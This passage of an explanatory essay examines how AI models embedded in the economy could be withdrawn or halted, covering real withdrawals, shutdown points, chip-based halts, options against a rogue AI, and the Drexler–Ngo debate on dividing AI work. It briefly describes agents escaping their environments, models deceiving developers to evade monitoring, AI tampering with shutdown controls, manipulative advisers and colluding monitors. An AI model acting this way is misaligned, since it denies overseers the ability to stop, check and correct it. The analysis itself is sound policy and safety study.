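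Michael now thinks it was a mistake to rely on a single model. The Pentagon has several suppliers, and removing Claude gave it practice at changing them, so dropping any one of them should be easier next time. But it got very little practice at working without any AI supplier, and it may have become more dependent on AI as a whole. In September, one official described refusing to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once.

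### The model that users wanted back

GPT-4o's users were attached to it in a way that few people at the Pentagon were attached to Claude. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it became the one most ChatGPT users talked to. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most users' menus. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as better at almost everything, but many users objected. Some had built working habits around GPT-4o, while others treated it as a friend or companion and found GPT-5 cold.

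Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o's particular qualities. Within days, paying subscribers could choose it again. OpenAI had the technical means and the authority to withdraw the model, and no regulator had stepped in, but it changed course because its customers were unhappy.

OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT lasted. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, and it did so despite new protests. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this could mean several hundred thousand people. Free users had been unable to choose the model since August, so the share among those who could must have been higher.

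Unlike in August, most users had already spent six months with newer models, and those who preferred GPT-4o had two weeks' notice. OpenAI also let other companies' programs keep calling GPT-4o through its interface for the time being, so a business that had built a product on it did not have to rewrite anything that week.

A newer model can easily replace an older one for someone who uses a chatbot to summarise documents, but even a more capable model may not replace a companion that someone values. The warmth that some users valued in GPT-4o also gave critics a reason to want it withdrawn. OpenAI had reversed an update in April 2025 because it made the model flatter people too much, and critics later blamed GPT-4o's tendency to agree for reinforcing some users' delusions. A regulator who withdraws an AI because people have become too attached to it is likely to face the strongest objections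 from the people the decision is meant to protect.

### Why one withdrawal took hours and another took months

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use before the order | 3 days | Since 2024 | 15 months at the first attempt, 21 at the second |
| Who decided | US government | The Pentagon, as a customer | OpenAI, as the developer |
| Time from order to end of use | Under 5 hours | 7 months | Same day, then 15 days |
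| Main substitute | Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, Google and xAI models | GPT-5 and later models |
| Certification of the substitute | Not needed for most users | Needed on classified networks | Not needed |
| Users' attachment | Slight | To tools they had built and preferred | Personal, for some |
| Reversed | After 19 days | No | Within days, then no |

Time in use alone doesn't explain why some models were harder to withdraw than others. GPT-4o had been available for about as long as the Pentagon had been using Claude, yet OpenAI removed it in a day. Most ChatGPT users could ask another model the same question. To replace Claude, Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, and the military could not put an uncertified model on a classified network.

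The speed of withdrawal also depended on who had to adapt. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o at once because its users did most of the adapting, and the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls, left the adapting to Anthropic and its customers. The Pentagon was ordering itself to give up a tool in wartime, so it allowed six months and a route to exemptions. The earlier cost-of-stopping calculation would predict this for an organisation that bears the consequences itself. The seven months therefore reflect both how long the Pentagon needed and how long it chose to take. If Anthropic had cut off the Pentagon on 6 March, analysts would have had to do more of their work by hand from that day.

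The same government also lost an AI model abruptly. NSA analysts heard that they would lose Mythos 5 within weeks of its release, while the Pentagon was still several months from ending its use of older versions of Claude. The loss made little visible difference, probably because the NSA had had little time to build anything on Mythos 5, although much of the agency's work is secret.

Both models that disappeared within a day soon came back, GPT-4o because customers complained and Fable 5 because the government accepted Anthropic's new safeguards. The agency official's bet on a settlement therefore seems fairly sensible, even though it failed. People who expect a withdrawal to be temporary have little reason to rebuild their systems or retrain their staff, and the longer they wait, the more a permanent withdrawal will hurt them.

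Three cases are too few to separate all these influences. The Pentagon had the longest phase-out, the strictest certification and a war, and nobody can tell how much time each of them added. A useful further case would be a hospital or bank that withdrew a model after several years of use, without a political dispute and with an independent record of what happened to its work.

### If every advanced model had to stop

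In all three cases, people could switch to another capable model. The cost that they suffered was therefore the difference between two AI systems, while a general stop would cost them the difference between having AI and not having it:

cost of losing Fable 5 = value of work with Fable 5 − value of work with Opus 4.8

cost of a general stop = value of work with Fable 5 − value of work without AI

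Suppose a programmer finishes 10 changes a week with Fable 5, 9.8 with Opus 4.8 and 5 without AI (these numbers are invented). Losing Fable 5 reduces output by 0.2 changes a week, and losing all AI reduces it by 5. Hua's study measured something like the first loss. Opus 4.8 was available throughout, so the study puts no limit on how large the second could be.

Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT was slightly closer to a general stop in AI use. Hua cites a study by Kreitmeir and Raschky that compared programmers in Italy with others in Europe and found no change in the overall output of experienced ones. But the ban covered one product for a few weeks, and other AI coding tools remained available. A similar ban today could easily have a different effect, because agents can now carry out long programming tasks and there is much more AI-written code to maintain.

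The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel are a small example of people working without any AI. They could still do the job because they had used spreadsheets for years and still had the software. Reuters did not report how much slower they were. The analysts who used Claude to sort intelligence on Iran would have faced a harder problem, because there may be more incoming material than all the available people could read. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News in March that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. Without AI, the military would presumably have had to process fewer targets, since it could not have hired and trained thousands of analysts during the war.

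The disruption also depends on which models have to stop. If a government withdrew only the newest generation, most people could return to the previous one, as they did in June. The evidence from programmers suggests that this would cause little disruption soon after release. It would become more disruptive with every month that companies spent building on the new models, and more so if developers had shut down the old ones in the meantime. A government that wants to keep this option therefore benefits if developers keep older models ready to run.

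If the order covered all advanced models, some of the obstacles that slowed the Pentagon would disappear, because nobody would have to choose a new supplier, certify its model or rewrite prompts for it. But people would have to do the work themselves or leave it undone, and the pressure to reverse the decision would be far greater. More than a hundred executives protested within two days even though the models they lost had a close substitute.

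Exemptions would also be harder to limit. The Pentagon's memo allowed them only where there was no viable alternative, a strict test in 2026 because several other companies offered models. Under a general stop, those models would be gone too, so many more users could truthfully claim that they had no alternative. The government would need a different test, such as whether people would die without the AI, and someone would have to apply it to thousands of uses under time pressure.

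## What would it take to stop an AI system used throughout the economy?

People can interrupt an AI system at many points, from a single task to the networks that connect the world's computers. A narrow stop is quick and disturbs few people, but it leaves most of the AI running. A broad stop reaches more copies, but it needs the cooperation of more companies and governments and also shuts down harmless services. The speeds in this table are rough estimates that assume whoever controls each point has already decided to act.

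| What stops | Who controls it | How fast | What else stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task | The user, or the firm running the agent | Seconds | Very little | Instructions already sent |
| One customer's access | The developer or a cloud company | Minutes to hours | The customer's harmless uses | All other customers |
| One model | The developer | Hours | Every product built on it | Other models, and copies the developer does not control |
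| One company's data centres | Their owner, or the power supplier | Hours | Other services on the same servers | Copies elsewhere |
| All large computing clusters | Many companies and governments | Months or more without preparation | Most advanced AI | Hidden chips and personal computers |
| The networks between computers | Operators in many countries | Hours to days, if it works at all | Payments, communications and much else | Copies running on local machines |

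### From one task to one company

Suppose an AI agent at a hospital starts ordering the wrong drug. The model only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the hospital's account at the supplier carries it out. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) argues that the program is therefore a good place to intervene, because the hospital can revoke the program's password whatever the model produces. AI agents have already acted outside the environments their developers assigned to them, so Perez wants the ability to stop an agent to depend on controls that the agent cannot alter.

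An agent that obeys every order to stop is also a problem. Perez cites one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. Something other than the agent has to verify the sender's identity and authority before a stop command takes effect.

Revoking the password doesn't cancel drug orders already placed. It may not stop the rest of the system either, because the program and the model usually run on servers owned by different firms. If the hospital shuts down the program, the model keeps running for its other users. The program may also still carry out instructions it has already received after the developer shuts down the model. Cutting the power stops whatever runs at that site, but it may also destroy records that investigators need.

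Closing a customer's account works only if the developer can tell its customers apart. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users in June 2026, so an order aimed at some customers ended up cutting off all of them. A customer who loses access to one model may also be able to switch to a competitor's within the hour.

Withdrawing a whole model affects every product built on it, including products whose users have never heard of the developer. Withdrawal does not affect copies on other people's computers, so the developer of an open-weights model cannot withdraw it. Even when a company controls every copy, outsiders cannot easily confirm that it has deleted them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company, to delete face-recognition algorithms it had trained on users' photographs without proper consent. The commission had to rely on the company's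 sworn statement that it had done so. Perez notes that people can copy a model quickly, and that further training can make the copy hard to recognise.

A data centre's owner can switch off the servers, and a power company can cut the electricity, but many data centres serve several customers. A shutdown aimed at one AI developer might also take down an airline's booking system. The developer may also rent space in other data centres, where its models would keep running. According to Perez, no AI law in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply, so a government that wanted to stop AI by shutting these off would need another source of legal authority.

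### Every large computing cluster

Stopping advanced AI everywhere would require governments to know where the necessary chips are. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, focuses on chips because training and running the most capable models takes large numbers of them, and only a few dozen advanced factories make them. Under the measures it describes, governments would trace chips through manufacturers' sales, gather them in a small number of registered data centres, and then monitor them or switch them off. Governments would also have to stop models from spreading to computers outside those data centres.

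Barnett and colleagues grade each measure by how ready the technology is. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Gathering AI chips in registered data centres | Medium |
| Monitoring or restricting chips at the data centre | High |
| Restricting chips through features built into them | Low |
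| Restricting chips through software | Low |
| Protecting models from theft | Medium |
| Limiting the release of open weights | High |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low |

These grades leave out politics. Inspectors need no new technology to count chips in a data centre, but they need permission to enter it, and a government that expects its rivals to cheat may refuse. Barnett and colleagues recommend starting to track chips soon because tracking them will only get harder. They acknowledge that a halt would greatly expand government power over AI. Some measures they list are intrusive, such as tracking where leading researchers are and whom they work for.

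How much a halt would harm the economy depends on whether it covers training new models or running existing ones. If governments stopped only training, a hospital could keep using its current triage software indefinitely. It would miss the next version's improvements but would not need a fallback. Barnett and colleagues point out, however, that if a dangerous model already exists, governments would have to restrict its use, and limits on training would matter less. Restricting use would do more economic harm because it would interrupt work that people already rely on.

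One proposal is a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Rival states could check each other's compliance fairly easily because chip factories are large, costly and fragile. But the moratorium would have to come early because it would not shut down chips already in use. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

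Their other proposal is for governments that act only after AI has done serious harm. After dealing with the emergency, they would monitor AI chips worldwide, and might either switch off all the chips or allow approved work to continue. This choice would matter a great deal to a society that depends on AI. If inspectors could reliably tell a hospital's triage software from a dangerous experiment, the hospital could stay open throughout. Otherwise, they would have to either leave some dangerous work running or shut down the hospital's AI along with everything else.

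Even a well-enforced halt would miss copies of AI models outside the registered data centres. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt personal computers, but they say this may not be possible if very capable models have already spread or if dangerous AI needs little computing power. Limiting open weights is technologically easy only for models that nobody has released yet.

### The networks and other last resorts

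If an AI had already spread around the world, governments might try to cut the connections between its copies. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers this and two other extreme measures for RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer assumes the AI is beyond human control, can keep functioning without human maintainers, and threatens either the US government or people everywhere. The paper covers only measures with global reach that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone, which excludes cutting power to particular data centres.

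There are three broad ways to shut down the internet, and none of them works well:

- **Stopping the routing of traffic.** The US government would need control of almost all the large network companies that form the internet's backbone, most of which are probably based abroad.
- **Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.** Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
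- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 existing or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Vermeer considers disconnecting everything in time physically impossible, although cutting the busiest connections would slow the AI's spread.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, because copies would keep running on whatever machines they had reached. People would have to find and shut down these copies without the internet, while payments, traffic control and much of industry were failing.

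Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. The buildings that house large data centres might shield the computers inside, but the pulse could severely damage the power grid, which people need at least as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

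The remaining option is to release other AI software that competes with the rogue AI for computing power or hunts down its copies. This would do less damage to infrastructure than the other options, and Vermeer thinks it is more likely to work, but nobody has built such software. It would have to be capable enough to defeat the rogue AI and remain under human control, and those requirements may conflict.

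Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and recommends preventing the situation and planning with other countries in advance. The analysis leaves out many local measures, so it does not show that an escaped AI would be unstoppable. But it suggests that an internet shutdown is a very poor way to stop AI that is merely embedded in the economy, because what people would use instead usually needs the internet too. An office that could manage for a month without AI might not manage for a day without e-mail, online records or a way to pay its suppliers.

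### Who has the authority?

Perez argues that in most past cases, what was missing was legal authority. The evidence comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. Perez took 1,400 incidents from between 2003 and 2026 and had two AI models from rival companies, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify each of them independently. The models followed written rules that Perez had fixed beforehand, and Perez used a set procedure to resolve their disagreements. After the removal of 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part, 1,213 remained:

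- In 241, someone or something stopped the AI.
- In 340, someone could have stopped it but did not.
- In 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the authority or the technology for it was missing.

Authority was missing in 506 of those 632 incidents, and technology in the other 126. An example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Its inaccuracy and racial bias were well documented, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. An example of missing technology is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky and nothing in the car could detect the danger in time.

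The pattern reversed for physical harm and for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. Authority was missing in 92% of the cases of economic harm but only 20% of the cases of physical harm. Among the 35 agentic cases, authority was missing in five and the technology was missing in the other 30. This exception may be a better guide than the overall result for AI that can act throughout the economy. But the evidence is thin, since 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

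The figure of 506 also depends on Perez's debatable rule that deepfakes and similar content count as legal gaps, on the grounds that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. Someone who thinks the main problem is the lack of a reliable way to screen out fakes would count many of these cases as technical gaps. The two models also agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, and Perez has no figure for how often they agreed on what was missing.

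None of the 1,213 incidents involved an AI that was impossible to stop even in principle. This is useful evidence about whether people can stop an AI, but the study's classification did not cover whether society could bear the loss. Many of the incidents concerned a single product or a faked video, which few people would miss. COMPAS is closer to the embedded case, because courts had built it into bail and sentencing decisions, but judges had made those decisions without it before and could do so again.

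Institutions (companies, courts, regulators and service providers) were responsible for 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the system for the other 32. In 2019, for example, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes. The regulator had the authority to stop the planes, and the grounding was tolerable because airlines could fly other aircraft in the meantime.

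### What the law requires so far

Perez also examined 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those, in the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system while it is running.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings them to a safe state. High-risk systems include those that decide who gets a loan or a job. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for many systems.

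The Act does not define a safe state. An organisation using a high-risk system must suspend it if the organisation has reason to think the system presents a risk, but no public authority may press the stop button. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) consider the requirement's practical value debatable in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. In the hospital group, a stop button would let a nurse halt the triage software on one ward, but it would not help the ward cope afterwards or affect the same model anywhere else.

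Under a broader provision of the Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it, and can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provision covers the model's availability on the European market, but Perez points out that it does not set out how to shut down the systems that already use the model, or in what order.

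California came close to adopting a broader requirement in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", covering training, the model itself and all versions of it under the developer's control, so it would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure".

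The infrastructure clause was sensible, since switching off a hospital's software without warning could kill people. But it would have been hard to apply, because a developer often doesn't know who depends on its model. A power company might use the model through a product bought from another firm, which bought access from a third. As AI became more embedded, the clause would also have given developers more reason not to use the switch that the bill required them to build.

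Perez, writing in early October 2026, found no American AI law that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report serious incidents, including cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither law empowers the office that receives these reports to intervene. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September, does not cover halting systems.

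The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to stop their models from answering, cut off particular users and shut systems down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company could ask for the decision to be reconsidered within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring ways to move essential work to a backup or an earlier version.

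The bill's main weakness is that the Secretary could act only after an incident had occurred. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for turning the AI back on. A company that doesn't know how to get its model restored has more reason to fight the order, and its customers cannot tell whether to wait or rebuild their systems.

Other countries already have some of these powers. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, lets state agencies suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and Perez considers it the most complete national law on the subject. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, though the recipient may refuse with good cause. But the law does not establish which agency should act first or who should carry out the shutdown, and officials could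 lose time deciding.

Perez proposes that every company able to halt part of an AI system should be legally required to maintain that ability. In an emergency, a regulator could order cloud companies and others to interrupt a particular activity. The regulator would give reasons for each order, limit the disruption to other users, and state what would allow the AI to resume. Each order would expire unless the regulator renewed it. Companies that share a system would also have to agree on a shutdown plan before using it.

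The case for binding plans is that voluntary cooperation is fragile. When the Conficker worm spread worldwide from late 2008, security companies and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. A participant later recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left.

Some researchers want chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their permission to run. An AI running on these chips would stop by default, so no one would have to shut it down. This is an attractive safeguard for a laboratory experiment, but in a hospital, a computer fault or labour dispute at the renewal office could take down working triage software.

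### Making a stop cheaper

Legal powers are of little use if stopping costs so much that nobody dares to use them. In the earlier invented example of deep dependence, stopping a service worth $10 million a day made sense only if the chance of a $20 billion disaster was above 16%. Preparation can lower that threshold even if the AI stays equally useful:

| Preparation | Share no fallback covers | Days to replace | Cost of stopping | Probability of harm that justifies stopping |
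|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 365 | $3.3 billion | 16% |
| Tested fallback | 40% | 365 | $1.5 billion | 7.3% |
| Tested fallback and second supplier | 40% | 90 | $360 million | 1.8% |

The second supplier helps only if its model is still running. If a government stops all advanced AI, the bottom row no longer applies and the threshold returns to 7.3%. An organisation that spends its whole preparation budget on a second AI supplier is ready for a supplier's failure or a ban on one model, but not for a general stop.

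A fallback also has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki note that running additional copies of a dangerous system can make it harder to interrupt, even though the copies look like useful spare capacity. A paper form, a simple program or a trained nurse is normally a worse substitute than another copy, but none of them will share the model's flaws.

The fallback can perform worse than the AI normally does. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to provide a minimum service during an interruption, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or keeping water running. American rules already require many of these organisations to plan for emergencies, but not to be able to work without AI. Maintaining this minimum service is much cheaper than maintaining a full replacement for the AI. A bank, for example, might keep enough staff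 to approve urgent payments by hand and let loan applications wait.

Some preparations limit the damage that an AI can do before anyone stops it. Perez suggests delaying certain irreversible actions, such as by holding a large transfer before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable for a time. Delays would have to be selective, because a patient may need a drug order to go through at once. Organisations could also keep copies of essential records where the AI cannot change them.

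Withdrawing AI in stages gives people time to prepare and lets a government start with the uses that are easiest to give up. Office chatbots might stop on the first day and hospital software several weeks later, once extra staff were in place. But the danger continues in the meantime. If there is a 0.01% chance each day of a $20 billion disaster, each day's delay has an expected cost of $2 million, which may be less than the harm from closing hospitals abruptly. At 1% a day, the expected cost is $200 million, and almost any immediate stop is better. The Pentagon could allow six months for removing Claude because it was not trying to stop an attack in progress.

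Rehearsals can show whether any of these plans would work. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials advising the president on a global cyberattack, without knowing at first that rogue AI agents were behind it. In the second round, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure with no known motive, according to RAND's fuller account. Identifying the attacker proved to be one of the most important needs, since a government that wrongly blamed another country might retaliate while the AI kept spreading.

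Such exercises test leaders' decisions, but not whether a hospital can find its patients' records after the president orders a shutdown. Testing that requires turning the software off for a shift and seeing what stops working. Many organisations would need to do this on the same day, because a hospital testing alone could borrow staff from neighbours that still have their AI, which it couldn't do in a real shutdown. Regulators could begin with regional tests of a few hours, at times when few patients would be at risk.

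### What chemical plants can teach

For decades, chemical plant operators have managed machinery that is dangerous both to run and to stop. A plant may hold materials under great heat and pressure, so cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion that a shutdown is meant to prevent. Engineers therefore plan the order of a shutdown in advance. Sensors trigger the shutdown when a reading crosses a set limit, and many plants are built so that a loss of power also moves the process towards a safe state.

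The rules also specify who may call for a shutdown. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of a unit order one. An AI company or a hospital could adopt a similar rule. An engineer who noticed something alarming would not have to persuade the chief executive first, and the person on duty could stop the system without wondering whether they would be fired for it.

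A safety system can itself become a target. In 2017, investigators found malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was built to reprogram the controllers responsible for emergency shutdowns. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An AI that could alter its own shutdown controls would pose a similar problem, except that the attack would come from the system the controls were meant to stop.

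A plant also has one operator, a fence around it and a safe state that engineers can specify. An AI service used throughout the economy has thousands of users, and a state that is safe for one may be dangerous for another. Pausing all automated payments might protect a bank from fraud but leave a hospital unable to buy drugs. When one refinery shuts down, others keep supplying fuel, but if every advanced model stopped at once, no other supplier could fill the gap, and people would have to rely on whatever other ways of working they had kept.

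## Does relying on human institutions keep AI under control?

The difficulty of removing an embedded AI would matter less if the institutions around it kept it doing what people want. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks they can do this. Organisations already get good results from clever people nobody fully trusts, and he expects the same methods to work on AI of any ability. Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague and five co-authors also expect AI to spread through institutions, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people in order to function, and that AI will end that dependence.

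### How Drexler would divide the work

Most early writing on superintelligence pictured a single agent that learns, plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed "comprehensive AI services" instead. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources. Together the services can do whatever a general AI could, because one of them develops new services.

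Drexler separates how much a system knows from how much it is trying to achieve, because a service can know a great deal and still have a narrow task. A perfect translation program would need to understand chemistry, sport and human motives, but it would only turn one text into another.

He restates the idea in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which he edited from Claude's summary of his earlier articles. There he calls artificial intelligence "a resource, not a thing". In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he divides a large project into four jobs. The right-hand column applies them to an invented example.

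| Job | Who does it | A hospital group's new emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing plans | Competing AI models | Several models submit designs, and others look for flaws |
| Choosing a plan | People, with AI advisers | The directors compare costs and risks, then pick a design |
| Carrying it out | Specialised AI agents | One agent orders materials and another schedules the builders, each with a budget and a deadline |
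| Checking the work | AI monitors that report to people | A separate system compares spending and progress with the plan |

Drexler expects this division to remove much of the danger because none of the AI systems has an open-ended goal. An agent that tries to make as much money as possible always has a use for more computers and a reason to avoid a shutdown, but one well optimised to order concrete by Friday for under $2 million has neither, because seizing power would take time and money away from the job.

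An adviser could still do harm by manipulating the people who choose. Drexler's solution depends on what the developer rewards. Suppose a proposed treatment is worth 10 points to a patient and the existing treatment is worth 4. If p is the probability that the patient accepts the advice, then:

expected result = p × 10 + (1 − p) × 4

An adviser rewarded for the expected result gains from being persuasive. If it raises the chance that the patient accepts from 50% to 90%, its score rises from 7 to 9.4, although the treatment is no better. An adviser rewarded for the result *if the patient accepts* scores 10 either way, so it has no reason to pressure the patient. This works only if someone can estimate what the treatment would do for each patient. If the hospital averaged the results of accepted advice, the adviser could raise its score by discouraging the sickest patients. Drexler also admits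 that competition may favour advisers that people find appealing over advisers that help them.

### Why no single system would need trust

In Drexler's scheme, a bad plan has to get past several critics, and any one of them can expose it. Suppose each of five critics has a 50% chance of noticing a flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But if the five are copies of one model and share its blind spots, that chance could be as high as 50%.

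The critics might also collude with the planners. Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few systems that have similar histories and goals, communicate freely, interact repeatedly, and can see what the others do. To avoid these conditions, the hospital group could use critics from several developers, restrict what they can send one another, and give them no memory of earlier projects. A critic trying to collude would then have to guess whether all the others would do the same.

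Current AI makes some of these conditions harder to meet. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises the 2019 report for neglecting foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had seemed to imply that companies would train a separate model for each task. Drexler has since clarified that he is dividing roles, not competence, so very capable general models could fill any or all of the roles. This preserves the division of labour but makes it harder to achieve the diversity that the critics in his scheme need. Tomašev and colleagues thought it an advantage that agents copied from one base model would be less likely to work against each other, but Drexler's scheme needs some agents to do so.

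Drexler doesn't claim that the result would be safe no matter who used it. People could use AI services to build a dangerous agent, and he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. He also expects organisations that use AI services to seek money and power, as they do now, so the company that owns the concrete-ordering agent may have less modest goals than the agent does.

### Would a single agent do better?

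Critics usually reply that integrated agents would outcompete divided services. Part of the argument comes from an older debate about "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves the decisions and actions to them. Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could resemble Google Maps, which scores possible routes and lets the driver choose. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern objects that people want to arrive without having to drive, and directions still leave the driving to them.

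Gwern's first argument is that the better an AI gets, the more speed its owner gains by removing the person who checks its decisions. Suppose an AI takes an hour to prepare a decision and a person takes an hour to check it. Removing the person cuts the total from 120 minutes to 60, which doubles the speed. If a newer AI takes one minute, removing the person cuts the total from 61 minutes to one, which makes the process 61 times as fast.

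High-speed trading firms already let software trade without human approval, because waiting for approval would mean missing the trade. Gwern points out that this also makes failures harder to contain. When software at Knight Capital went wrong, people had trouble finding the fault before the losses mounted.

The second argument is that acting makes an AI better at thinking. A system that can choose its own data, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that waits for questions. Researchers who can adjust a medical trial as results arrive may need far fewer patients than those following a fixed plan. Gwern adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. But this compares only performance, and a hospital might reasonably prefer a slightly worse system whose work its staff can check.

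In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) agrees with Drexler that AI services will probably replace people in most difficult jobs before any single system can do everything. His objection about what happens next is that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Some work is also hard to divide among separate services. Ngo wrote his comments with an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and revised that impression as he wrote. It is hard to see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use the same mental abilities for most of their tasks, so a developer might save money by building those abilities once. Foundation models are evidence for Ngo's point, since one model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions.

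Somebody or something must also decide which services to use. Ngo suspects that an AI able to do this for any new task would need to understand the world broadly and plan over long periods. It would then resemble the agent Drexler hoped to avoid, and it could use all the other services.

AI companies are building agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because users want them and they make business sense. But recent products also give Drexler's view some support. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, he describes the spread of systems in which one model directs many specialised agents. These systems divide labour, although the model in charge could also be Ngo's dangerous coordinator.

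### Drexler's answer about speed

Drexler accepts that a single agent may be best for a narrow, fast task such as driving a car, but he opposes merging the planning, choosing, acting and checking of a large project into one opaque process.

Drexler's 2019 report also distinguishes tactical from strategic decisions. People will hand over missile defence and fast trading to AI because responding slowly means losing. They have much less reason to hand over strategic decisions, which have higher stakes and allow more time. The United States, for example, has spent decades revising a nuclear strategy that allows for a response within minutes. An AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options, and a person in a hurry could choose one almost at once.

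This answers the argument about speed well. If the hospital directors spend an hour each month choosing among plans that agents then carry out for weeks, removing the directors would save almost no time. Gwern's calculation applies when people must approve every step.

Having people choose from a short menu of plans is a weaker answer to Ngo's argument about quality. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can't improve on the AI's strategy or on how other AI systems carry it out. The company then has no reason to keep that person, and may end up with one combined system whose goal is to maximise shareholder value. Something similar happened in chess when human players began to make their engines' moves worse. A short menu limits the damage a person can do by choosing badly. If the options are worth 100, 98 and 95 to the company, the worst choice loses only 5. But whoever writes the menu then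 makes most of the decision. If all three plans close the same rural hospital, the directors have not really decided to close it. They keep control only if they can reject the whole menu and get another from an independent source.

Drexler expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful forces them out, which may well be true of chief executives and presidents. According to Ngo, Drexler also agrees that an AI system maximising shareholder value would be dangerous, and considers that threat more relevant than the others. But even if every director kept firm control of the company's AI, employees, customers and citizens might not keep much influence over the directors. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* makes the related point that a system can drift in a bad direction even if all its parts behave well, and gives harmful corporations made up of good people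 as one comparison.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examine that drift in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people much of what they want, though far from perfectly. People bring this about partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. But institutions also respond to people because they depend on human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate choices, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

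People and the economy depend on each other. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because someone else pays for the buyer's work. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages disappear, and businesses lose their main reason to make what ordinary people want.

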